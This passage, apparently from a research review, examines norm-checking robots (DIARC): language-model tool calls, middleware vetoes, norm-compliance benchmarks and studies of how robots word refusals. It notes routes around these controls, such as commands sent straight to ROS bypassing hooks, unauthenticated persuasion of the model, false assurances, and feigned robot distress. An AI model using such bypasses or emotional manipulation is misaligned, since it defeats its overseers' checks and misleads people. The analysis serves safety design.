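If a designer swapped the two priorities, the robot would buy one item, steal the other and leave. Asked why it had left with something it hadn't bought, it would answer that it could have avoided doing so, but only by breaking more important rules. This answer would be as accurate and fluent as the one it gave with the original priorities. Participants in the 2019 study saw only a robot with sensible priorities, so their trust ratings don't show whether they would have noticed a bad ranking. The follow-up questions at least give people a way to find one.

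Arnold and colleagues hold that an answer that refers to norms describes why the robot acted but doesn't clear it of blame. They value such answers because they make the robot's norms visible, so people can dispute them.

A planner can weigh only the norms it has. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waiting to cross a street blocked the kerb ramp and left a student in a wheelchair stuck in the road. The robot had no norm about getting in people's way. With the planner and explanation system described here, it could have accurately explained why it was waiting, but without such a norm it would still have blocked the ramp.

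The available actions also limit a justification. The vacuum cleaner was no longer justified in damaging itself once Kasenberg and Scheutz gave it a way to warn the human. Similarly, the shopping robot might have phoned its owner or asked the shop to hold the watch, but its model contains neither action, so its answers to "why" questions cannot mention them.

The explanation method also assumes that the robot acted as well as its norms allowed, so Kasenberg and colleagues left out the case in which the counterfactual is better than what the robot did. If the robot chose poorly because its model of the shop was wrong, it will never say that it should have acted differently, no matter how many questions the person asks.

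## How norm checks apply to actions requested by language models

In the systems described so far, a person's command reaches the Goal Manager through DIARC's own parser, pragmatics and belief rules. Scheutz and Krause added a second route, in which the person talks to a language model that picks from the robot's actions and sends them to DIARC as requests. Some of DIARC's norm checks still apply to these requests, but others need information that the model doesn't pass on.

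### From tool call to goal

A language model acts by writing a tool call, a structured request for other software to run a function. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, sets a common format for such requests. Each tool has a name, a description in English and a schema that lists its inputs and their types. The schema catches malformed calls, but MCP has no standard place for a tool's preconditions or effects. The description can mention that an object must be within reach, but the protocol does not enforce this.

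Scheutz and Krause turn DIARC actions into MCP tools. When a language model calls one, a short program submits the matching goal to the Goal Manager, which treats it like any other goal. Their example is a person's request, "Please hand me the blue bottle."

1. The model calls `findObject("blue bottle")`. DIARC searches the camera's view and returns an identifier such as `physobj_7`, which the model needs because DIARC picks up particular objects, not descriptions.
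2. The model calls `pickUp("physobj_7")`, and this becomes a goal.
3. Before the arm moves, the Goal Manager checks that the bottle is visible and within reach.
4. If something now hides the bottle, the check fails. DIARC can send the model the failed condition, `not(visible(physobj_7))`, or look again from another position and retry.

Scheutz and Krause implemented both tools and connected them to qwen3:8b, a small model with 8 billion parameters that they ran themselves. They report that the model inferred the two-call sequence from the tool descriptions, and that the precondition checks detected choices the robot couldn't carry out. They don't report the number of trials or a success rate.

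This implementation checks visibility and reach, which are not norms, so it shows that DIARC can stop impossible actions but not that it can stop improper ones. The same check would work for a norm if a designer wrote it as a precondition. For example, if picking up an object required that using it was proper, a call to pick up Ravenna's mug would fail regardless of how the model had arrived at it.

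### What DIARC no longer sees

The goal in the published `pickUp` code specifies the robot and the object but not the person who asked. DIARC's role rules start from somebody's `want`, so they don't apply, and the tool submits the goal as if the robot had already adopted it. A visitor who persuaded the model to call the tool would get the same result as a supervisor. Scheutz and Krause acknowledge that the tools still need authentication and authorization.

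The model also submits one goal at a time, without sending DIARC its overall plan. If that plan were to bring Sam both keys to the medicine cabinet, DIARC would receive two separate requests, and a planner that checks whole plans would not receive the full plan.

Explanations also become less reliable. The published tools return a status, plus an identifier for searches, but no reason for a failure. The model therefore has to generate the reply itself, and could give the person a plausible reason unrelated to the failure. In the bottle scenario, the model does receive the failed condition, but it still generates the wording, whereas DIARC's 2022 explanations came directly from the rule that blocked the action.

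DIARC can check a tool call, but *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* describes a tighter link, in which the learned model outputs seven numbers that directly specify the robot's next small movement. DIARC can't apply the preconditions for "pick up" to those numbers, so it would have to infer what the arm was doing from the symbols it extracts from the network.

### A veto in the middleware

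Calls between components travel through TRADE, DIARC's middleware. Scheutz (2025), in *The TRADE Middleware for Advanced Robotic Architectures*, compares it with the Robot Operating System (ROS), the usual middleware in robotics. He argues that ROS 2's developers improved the communication layer beneath ROS but paid little attention to the architecture above it. TRADE has features that ROS lacks, including system-wide locks and service monitoring.

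Under TRADE, each component registers its capabilities as services with typed inputs, and other components search for services by name, type or group. For example, a component could search for any service called `moveTo` that belongs to a certain robot. Developers can attach code, called a hook, to run before or after each call to any service. A hook that runs before the call can log it, change it or block it.

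Scheutz and Krause use the example of a delivery to illustrate a veto. A language-model agent coordinating warehouse work needs a package moved from a loading dock to a laboratory. The corridor past the biosafety area is restricted during operating hours.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | The agent finds a mobile robot that offers a `deliver` service and calls it |
| Inspection | Before the call goes through, a hook lets a policy component compare the robot's planned route with the restriction |
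| Veto | The route uses the corridor, so the policy component blocks the call before the robot moves |
| Structured rejection | The agent receives a message that identifies the violated constraint |
| New route | The agent asks for a plan that avoids the zone, the robot proposes one, and the policy component approves it |
| Delivery | The robot sets off and reports its progress, and the log keeps the blocked attempt as well |

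The veto applies whether or not the language model follows the restriction. If the restriction were only stated in the model's instructions, the model might fail to follow it. The rejection also specifies the constraint, so the agent can look for an alternative instead of stopping.

The policy component can check only information that is in the call or that it can look up. A request that named a package and a destination but no route would not specify which corridors the robot would use. A check before the call would also miss a restriction that took effect while the robot was in the corridor, so the movement action would need an operating condition.

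Scheutz and Krause say that external agents have no unmonitored channel into the system. This is true only if every command to the motors passes through TRADE. Many robots also run ROS, and a program that sent movement commands straight to ROS would bypass the hooks.

The corridor delivery is a hypothetical example. The two tools Scheutz and Krause implemented can find and pick up objects, but they can't plan a route or deliver a package. The paper proposes six kinds of measurement but reports no results for any of them. They include the share of unsafe requests that the policy component blocks and how often an agent finds an acceptable plan after a veto.

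The paper also lists unsolved problems. A model may represent a task in terms that match none of DIARC's actions. Its choice of tools varies from run to run, which makes faults hard to reproduce. Outside agents could advertise abilities they don't have, and anyone who gained access to a robot's tools could cause physical harm. Developers still have to code the hooks by hand, and Scheutz and Krause want to replace these hooks with a formal language for safety policies.

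Other groups have arrived at similar designs. Lee, Chae and Park (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Physical AI*, also argue that middleware is the right layer for controlling learned models on robots. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which software checks each tool call against its schema and scene-dependent preconditions, and rejects invalid calls before they reach the motion planner.

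### Which mug the speaker means

If a person in a kitchen says, "Hand me the mug," and the language model calls `findObject("mug")`, the robot may hand over a dirty mug. DIARC's preconditions don't rule this out, because a dirty mug can be just as visible and reachable as a clean one. To prevent it, the call would have to specify a clean mug, or DIARC would need a norm against serving dirty ones.

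DIARC has used such norms on a physical robot. Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz added a set of logical rules to the step that matches phrases with objects in *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*. If several objects fit a phrase, the rules remove those that would violate a norm in the current context. An autonomous Fetch robot, told to grab the mug, took the dirty one when it was cleaning up and the clean one when it was cooking, though the researchers had told it which context it was in. GPT-3, an early language model, chose the clean mug for both serving and cleaning.

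Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested language models on this problem. They wrote 120 short scenes, each with a task, several objects and an ambiguous request, and 210 people chose the object they thought the speaker meant. The researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the object favoured by the norm won or tied the vote. They then used templates to vary the objects and settings, producing 9,000 test items. There are 1,000 items for each of seven norms, such as serving with clean items, and for each of two conflicts between norms.

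Twelve models answered under three conditions. They saw the scene described in English alone, in English and formal logic, or in English and formal logic with a list of the norms.

| Model | English only | With logic | With logic and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 54.0% | 38.7% | 54.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
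| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| Average of all twelve | about 44% | about 44% | about 71% |

The logical version made no difference on average, so unclear descriptions were probably not the main problem. The list of norms helped most models a great deal. GPT-4.1 went from missing about two items in five to missing almost none, so it could apply the norms but often didn't without the list. However, the list was short and came from the test's creators, and a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen wouldn't have one.

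The models' low scores should also be compared with people's answers. In the 51 scenes, people chose only the favoured object in half of their 460 answers. In another third they chose it along with other objects, and in the remaining sixth they left it out. Agreement between them was low, even though these were the scenes where the votes had matched the researchers' expectations. People could tick several objects, so their answers aren't directly comparable with the models' scores. Still, a model that "failed" an item may have given an answer that many people would accept. For a real robot, asking a clarifying question would often be better than giving either answer, but the researchers deliberately left that option out of the test.

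The results therefore support writing down the norms that matter. They don't establish how much worse than people the models are.

### Newer models

Ten of the twelve models were small and open-weight, and the newest was GPT-4.1. Nobody appears to have published results for later models on the same items, but researchers have run related tests on later models.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 everyday tasks in a simulator. Each task had an acceptable and an unacceptable way of reaching the goal, such as waiting in a queue or cutting through it. When the instructions didn't mention the norm, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. A reminder of the general type of norm raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. When the task was to return a shared object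 or wash a used dish, no model complied without a reminder.

On a harder task, newer models show the same pattern as GPT-4.1. They also broke the norm in more than a third of trials when given the exact rule. Putting norms into a model's instructions is therefore not enough on its own, and a check outside the model would still be useful.

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) used such a check to score 23 models. They wrote each danger as a logical condition on an action, much as a DIARC designer would write a forbidden state. For example, putting a knife on a table is dangerous if a child is near. The models received the facts of the scene but not the danger conditions. On the harder tasks, Gemini 3 Pro produced a workable plan more than 99% of the time, but over a quarter of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5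 did best, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was dangerous. Normative dangers, such as invading someone's privacy, accounted for about 16% of the tasks where the danger was easiest for models to avoid and about 43% of those where it was hardest.

### Rules outside the model

Scheutz has argued for some time that norms should have their own place in a robot. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, he prefers the phrase "norm alignment" to "value alignment" because, he says, machines have no values. He describes norms as regulating what people do together. For example, holding an open umbrella over one's head in a meeting violates a norm without offending anyone's values. He would build principles such as the law and politeness into a robot from the start, then adapt them to the local culture.

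Scheutz also wants a check that doesn't rely on the language model. ChatGPT once credited him with a book he never wrote, and a model that invents a plausible book could also invent a plausible sequence of actions. He holds a patent on a system that tests a copy of a robot's software in simulation. If the copy violates a norm, the system can override the real robot or shut it down.

Scheutz concedes that the weakness of this position is coverage. The rules on the Fetch robot covered 20 combinations of circumstances. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, object that somebody has to translate each norm into logic by hand, which limits such systems to simplified environments. They would instead use language models to learn and reason about norms. They asked five models about short stories in which people kept or broke a norm, such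 as knocking before entering a room. The two best models answered more than 96% of the questions about written stories correctly, but all five did worse on stories told as comic strips.

This is compatible with the results of Zhao and colleagues. Chowdhury and colleagues asked the models what the norm was and whether somebody had broken it. In the simulator, the models had to recognize an unmentioned norm while doing another task.

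Lack of norm knowledge was not the models' main problem there. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms from a large database, its compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. When they instead described the relevant facts of the scene, without stating any norm, it rose to 67.1%. DIARC's rules also depend on some component to supply the facts. A language model with a camera could do so, but the check would then rely on its interpretation of the camera images and would no longer be fully independent of the model.

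Language models could also propose the missing norms. Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz suggest having them draft rules in logic, which people would validate and DIARC's reasoner would then apply. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system that adds newly identified rules to a written store for later tasks. One model plans, and a second checks the plan. If the plan fails, the second model returns the rules that apply, and the first tries again. After three failures, the robot requests human help. Because the checker is a learned model, it can miss a violation of a rule already in the store, which a logical check would catch if the facts were right.

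Some proposed norms will be wrong. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to name the relevant norm in a scene. With its help, Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rose from 21.6% to 50.2%, but the small model named the right norm only 67.3% of the time. A robot that stored every suggestion as a permanent rule would soon have many bad ones, so human review matters, even though it brings back some of the labour the models were meant to save.

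A false exception to a norm, such as "the owner has agreed" or "someone will catch you", can be more harmful than a needless prohibition because it can remove the only rule that prevents harm. A needless prohibition usually just means that a person has to do a task themselves, such as fetching a mug. A designer could therefore let a language model propose prohibitions but not exceptions. DIARC's trust requirement could block the exceptions if the robot treated the model as a speaker whose unverified claims it doesn't believe.

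## What people do and think when a robot rejects a command

When a norm check stops a robot from carrying out an order, the person may drop the idea, repeat the order, do the task themselves or like the robot less. Scheutz's group began to study these reactions in 2012, three years before it published DIARC's rules for refusing. Most of the later experiments on how a robot should word a refusal come from Williams's group.

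### The red tower

In the protest experiments, participants tell a Nao robot to knock down soda-can towers, believing they are testing software that understands speech. Two towers are finished when the participant arrives. The robot puts the last can on a third, red tower, expresses pride in it and later asks the participant to be careful around it. The participant must get the robot to knock down at least one tower and is told that more would be better.

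The robot knocks over the other two towers when told to, but objects to destroying the red one.

| Order to knock down the red tower | The robot's response |
|---|---|
| First | It says that it has just built the tower |
| Second | It pleads that it worked really hard on it |
| Third | It says "Please, no," kneels with its head in its hands and sobs |
| Fourth | It shuffles to the tower with its head down and knocks it over, sobbing before and after |

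These were Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden experimenter operates the robot, so they test how people react to an objection but can't show whether DIARC would have raised one.

In the first experiment, about half of the people whose robot protested left the red tower standing, while nobody did in the comparison group, where the robot obeyed without protest. *When Robots Object*, by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, reports these results as background to its own 2015 experiment. Across the whole series, between a third and a half of participants stopped before the robot had made all its objections, according to the 2021 review by Briggs and colleagues.

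The researchers then tried to find out why the protest worked. People might heed a robot because they see it as an agent, or as something that can be wronged, in which case a humanlike body might matter. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) compared the Nao with the Create, a non-humanlike robot related to the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The initial results showed no significant difference in what people did or in how much agency they attributed to the robot.

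| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Protest or no protest | About half relented with protest, nobody without |
| Whether the protesting robot or another robot had built the tower | The effect did not depend on it |
| Humanoid or non-humanoid robot | No significant difference in behaviour or agency ratings |
| Spoken or written protest | 8 of 21 relented with speech and 11 of 21 with writing, not a significant difference |

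The 2015 experiment, a live study with 42 students at Tufts, tested whether the voice was responsible. For half of the students, the robot's words appeared on a laptop that beeped with each message, and an emoticon replaced the sobbing.

The sample was so small that a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 16 percentage points in favour of speech to 44 in favour of writing. The paper nevertheless concludes from a further analysis that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, which seems to be a slip, because more people relented in the written group. It is safer to conclude that a protest can work without being spoken.

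The robot's objection often delayed the destruction of the red tower without preventing it. After hearing it, 29 of the 42 participants sent the robot to a different tower, but 13 of those 29 later had it knock down the red one.

### What carries over to an autonomous robot

A DIARC robot with the 2015 rules would probably not have objected. The participant has authority over it, and falling soda cans are unlikely to harm anyone, so the robot would be obligated to obey and not permitted to decline. To produce the objection, a designer would have to add a norm against destroying something someone has just made. Even then, the robot's reason would differ from the one participants heard, since "I worked really hard on it" appeals to sympathy and doesn't mention a rule.

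The participants also lost very little by sparing the tower, because they could complete the task with either of the other two and gained nothing by insisting. Someone who wants the money in a colleague's wallet has a stronger motive, and the tower experiments don't show whether a robot's objection would stop that person.

The figures also don't estimate how many bad commands DIARC would prevent. The hidden operator made the robot give in on the fourth order, so the outcome depended on the participant. A DIARC robot that derives a norm violation keeps refusing until its beliefs change. Persuasion still matters after the refusal, because a person who accepts the objection drops the plan, while one who doesn't can carry it out without the robot or try to overcome the refusal with a false assurance, such as a promise to catch the robot. Nobody measured either workaround in the tower experiments.

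Because an operator controlled the robot, participants also didn't see the errors an autonomous robot would make. A DIARC robot will sometimes misunderstand a harmless command and object to something that nobody asked for. People who have heard several mistaken objections may start to ignore the justified ones. Researchers can't observe this effect in a single session where the robot makes only one objection, which is correct.

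The findings on robot appearance and written objections are more useful, although the samples were small, because several of the robots that have run DIARC look nothing like a person and some settings are too noisy for speech. Designers have some reason to expect that people will take an objection seriously when it comes from such a robot or appears as text on a screen.

### Persuasion by displayed distress

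Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* quotes the researcher Wieringa as saying that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that can pretend to be distressed.

One could defend a robot's fake distress, such as sobbing, when it keeps someone from hurting another person. People raise their voices and plead when something serious is at stake, and a robot that objects in an even tone may fail to convey the urgency. Most people would probably forgive the deception if it prevented an injury.

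But making people feel guilty works equally well for a bad cause. A manufacturer could make a robot sob whenever its owner tried to cancel a subscription. Sobbing also misleads people about why the robot objects. Researchers have worked hard to make DIARC's explanations match the facts and rules behind its decisions, but the tower robot sobbed without having any internal state that corresponded to grief. A designer could link a sad posture to DIARC components' evaluations of how well they are working, but people would still take it for suffering.

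The 2021 review makes a related objection to robots pretending to accept improper commands and then never carrying them out. This misleads people about the robot, and they may stop trusting it when they find out. Pretending to be distressed carries the same risk.

There is also some evidence that the sobbing was unnecessary. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz asked the participants who had spared a tower why they did so. In the spoken condition, four of the six who answered mentioned the emotional display. In the written condition, ten of eleven mentioned the robot's reluctance, and only one mentioned the crying posture. The written protest still included kneeling and an emoticon, so it didn't test a plain objection. Until someone tests the same words without any display of distress, the case for making robots sob is weak.

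### Matching the force of a refusal to the violation

A robot's refusal can offend people even when the robot shows no distress. Politeness theory, a branch of linguistics, explains this with the idea of face, the public self-image people want to preserve. Refusing a command on moral grounds threatens the speaker's face because it implies disapproval of what they wanted. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams proposed that a robot's refusal should threaten face in proportion to the severity of the violation.

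In this experiment, 58 people watched films in which someone asks Pepper for a hint in a board game or for a look in an absent player's wallet. Pepper responds with either a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or a rebuke that ends "It's wrong!" Each viewer saw all four combinations and rated the robot's harshness on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant just right.

| Request | Mild question | Rebuke |
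|---|---|---|
| A hint | About right (Bayes factor 1.4) | Too harsh (88,850) |
| A look in the wallet | Not harsh enough (2.7) | About right (3.0) |

The pattern matches what Jackson, Wen and Williams predicted, but the evidence is strong only for the finding that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint. A Bayes factor below 3 barely favors one hypothesis over another. That rebuke was also the only reply that clearly made viewers like the robot less (Bayes factor 96). Jackson and colleagues suggest that a robot in doubt should choose the milder wording, which is reasonable if the aim is to be liked. But in the wallet scene, viewers found the mild question much too polite, and a real person might answer "Yes, I'm sure."

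The rebuke was more direct than the question, was phrased as a statement, and was the only one of the two that called the request wrong. The films therefore can't show which of these differences made it harsher.

Viewers' reactions also depended on gender. The 2021 review reports a repeat of the experiment with 118 people, in which the researchers varied the apparent gender of the robot and of the person making the request. After a strong refusal, men liked a male-presenting robot more and a female-presenting robot less. Viewers also found the robot too polite when it refused a man, and not harsh enough when the man's request was a serious violation. A robot that learned to refuse in the way people rated best would therefore learn some of their prejudices.

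Wen and Williams warn in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) that a response of the wrong severity can make communication less effective and damage rapport. Choosing the right severity takes far more information than DIARC's norm formats contain. According to the 2021 review, the robot should consider how important the norm is, how badly the command would violate it, whether the speaker knew this, and how sure it is of each point. It also has to judge how much blame the speaker deserves for asking, how much of that blame a robot in its position may express, and how much blame the robot itself will receive for refusing.

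Bystanders complicate the choice further, because a rebuke in front of colleagues may do more to uphold the norm, but the speaker loses more face. The review proposes an experiment with 72 combinations of command, reply, participant's role, and the social standing of the robot and of an observer.

### Direct and indirect wording

People soften criticism in several ways, some of which may sound wrong coming from a robot. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) tested four of these ways in a laboratory with 31 university students. Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated the test online in *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2026) with 200 people, most of them white and North American.

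The participants watched short films about two people, Sam and Riley, building circuits with a robot called Team Robot. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to do something improper. Of these requests, viewers rated tampering with the codes that determine the participants' pay as the most wrong (6.5 out of 7) and a playful prank as the least wrong (3.6), with cheating and bullying in between. Each person saw four films, which together covered every request and every style of reply once. The table gives the average ratings of the replies. For fit, 4 means the reply was as harsh as the request deserved, and lower numbers mean it was too polite.

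| Style of reply | Fit | Effective (out of 7) | Appropriate (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt: says plainly what is wrong | 3.75 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal: direct, with apologies and deference to rules | 2.90 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Familiar: informal, with terms of endearment and appeals to being on the same team | 3.39 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hinting: generalises or understates, without openly criticising | 3.35 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

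Participants rated the two direct styles as more effective and appropriate than the two indirect ones. According to the paper, they also found indirect wording uncanny or irritating, but the style made no difference to how natural the replies seemed, and only five of the 200 participants discussed the robot's choice of language in their comments, which are weaker evidence than the ratings.

Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", in which the robot varies its harshness with the violation but always speaks directly. They suggest the blunt style for violations with material consequences and the formal one for social violations. The experiment supports direct speech much more strongly than switching between the two styles, which were about equally effective overall. There was also evidence against the idea that the most effective style depended on the violation.

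The paper also reports no support for full proportionality, because no style fitted particular violations especially well. But this is a poor test on the fit scale. If viewers compare how harsh a reply is with how harsh it should be, a worse request will lower the fit of every style by a similar amount, and no style will stand out. Average fit did drop, from 3.88 for replies to the prank, which is close to the ideal, to 2.83 for replies to the pay tampering. In 2019, Jackson and colleagues took a similar pattern in their harshness ratings as support for proportionality. People do seem to want a firmer reply to a worse request, but these four styles may not offer enough range to provide it.

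Many participants had questions and concerns that better wording can't address. About 20 asked what data the robot collected or who would see it, including whether it would report Riley. Sixteen raised concerns about the robot's power over workers, and around 15 about its creators' values and biases. Mott and colleagues argue that the risks of a robot that can observe and judge people may sometimes outweigh the benefit of its rebukes.

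DIARC's explicit norms partly address this, because people can inspect them to see whose rules the robot enforces. But to apply its rules about roles, the robot must also store who wanted what. In an office like Riley's, a manager with access to that information would have a list of improper requests and the names of the people who made them.

The 2021 review also concludes from people's sensitivity to wording that designers should not leave a robot's refusals entirely to a neural language model. Its example is GPT-3, which later models have far surpassed. The question is still relevant because the language model words the reply in Scheutz and Krause's design. None of these experiments compares a language model's refusals with DIARC's.

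### When a command is both wrong and too difficult

When a command is both wrong and beyond a robot's abilities, a robot that mentions only its inability may seem willing to do wrong, and one that mentions only the norm may seem able to carry out the command. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked people which reasons they preferred to hear.

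The films show a Nao robot between two people, one of whom, Gabbie, is asleep. The other person tells the robot to do something to Gabbie with a cup. The contents of the cup determine how wrong the command is, and the movement determines how difficult it is to carry out.

| | Push it onto Gabbie (somewhat challenging) | Drop it on Gabbie (very difficult) | Throw it at Gabbie (nearly impossible) |
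|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cup | Rude | Rude | Rude |
| Cup of water | Distressing | Distressing | Distressing |
| Cup of hot coffee | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

The researchers recruited 97 participants online and showed each of them three of the nine commands. After each command, the participants watched four refusals and picked the one they preferred. All four began with "I cannot do that." One gave no reason. Another added the norm, for example that the act would harm Gabbie and be really wrong. A third gave the robot's chance of failing, which was 10, 50 or 100 percent depending on the movement. The last gave both reasons.

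Hanson and colleagues tested four competing predictions:

- People always want both reasons.
- They want whichever reason is stronger in the situation.
- They always want the norm, and the inability only when it is serious.
- They always want the inability, and the norm only in some cases.

The table shows how the 291 choices fell.

| | No reason | Norm only | Inability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
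| Push | 8 | 47 | 5 | 37 |
| Drop | 7 | 40 | 3 | 47 |
| Throw | 5 | 45 | 5 | 42 |
| Empty cup | 8 | 42 | 5 | 42 |
| Water | 7 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| Hot coffee | 5 | 48 | 2 | 42 |
| **All choices** | **20** | **132** | **13** | **126** |

*The first three rows and the next three divide the same choices in different ways.*

People chose a refusal that mentioned the norm 89% of the time. They were almost evenly split on whether the robot should also mention its inability, and neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the movement changed this. For each factor, the data fit the hypothesis of no effect more than 7,000 times better than the hypothesis of an effect. That may overstate the certainty, because the calculation appears to treat the choices as independent although each person made three.

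In their comments, people who preferred the norm alone said the norm was the reason that mattered. One objected that the robot's throwing ability shouldn't decide whether it throws liquid on somebody. Those who wanted both reasons valued the extra detail. Some thought hearing about the inability would stop the person from insisting, and one pointed out that a user might otherwise ask the robot to throw something away.

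Hanson and colleagues conclude that robots should always mention the norm but mention the inability only selectively. The first recommendation has good support within this setting. The experiment offers little guidance on when to mention the inability, because people were about as likely to want both reasons when the robot had a 10 percent chance of failing as when it was certain to fail. This partly contradicts the prediction that people would want to hear about an inability only when it was serious, though Hanson and colleagues count the result as partial support.

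Two features of the experiment could have made the robot's inability seem less worth mentioning than it would be in practice. The researchers had told participants beforehand what the robot found difficult, so they learned nothing new when the robot gave that reason. Every command was also clearly wrong. Even the one involving the empty cup was rated 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness. When a command breaks only a minor custom, such as borrowing a colleague's pen without asking, people might care more about whether the robot can pick up the pen.

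The participants also chose without time pressure and did not give the command themselves, so their preferences may not hold for someone who needs the robot's help in a hurry.

### One failed check, one reason

The procedure in Briggs and Scheutz's 2015 work stops at the first condition that fails and reports only that one. Hanson and colleagues list the work among systems that communicate all the reasons for a refusal, though elsewhere in their paper they note that it considers its conditions in a particular order.

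The 2015 and 2022 procedures both check skills before norms. If a DIARC robot that had never been taught to throw were told to throw hot coffee at Gabbie, it would therefore refuse by saying only that it doesn't know how. People in the experiment picked that kind of answer least often, in 13 of 291 choices.

If someone then taught the robot to throw, the same command would pass the knowledge check but break the safety rule, and the robot would answer that throwing the coffee is unsafe. Its reason would change from technical to moral, although the act was equally wrong both times. Someone who heard only the first answer might take it as an invitation to teach the robot to throw.

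The Action Interpreter checks for prohibitions first, so if throwing is forbidden, a robot that knows how to throw but has a jammed gripper would report the prohibition. DIARC's designers could make the dialogue component consistent with the Action Interpreter by moving the question about norms ahead of the one about knowledge.

This change looks fairly easy for the 2015 safety rule. The rule applies to the outcome the person wants, so the belief component could derive that scalding Gabbie is unsafe without a script for throwing. The change is harder for forbidden states, because the Action Interpreter checks them against an action's stored effects, and an action the robot has never learned has no stored effects.

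Reordering the checks would still produce only one reason. To give both, the robot would have to continue checking after the first failure and store the results. DIARC already has places to store them, since the clarification algorithm keeps a reason for each reading it rejects and the Action Interpreter can report several failed preconditions together. The robot could then state the norm immediately and mention its inability only if the person asked. This might suit both halves of Hanson and colleagues' participants, but they could not choose it because each film ended with the robot's first reply.
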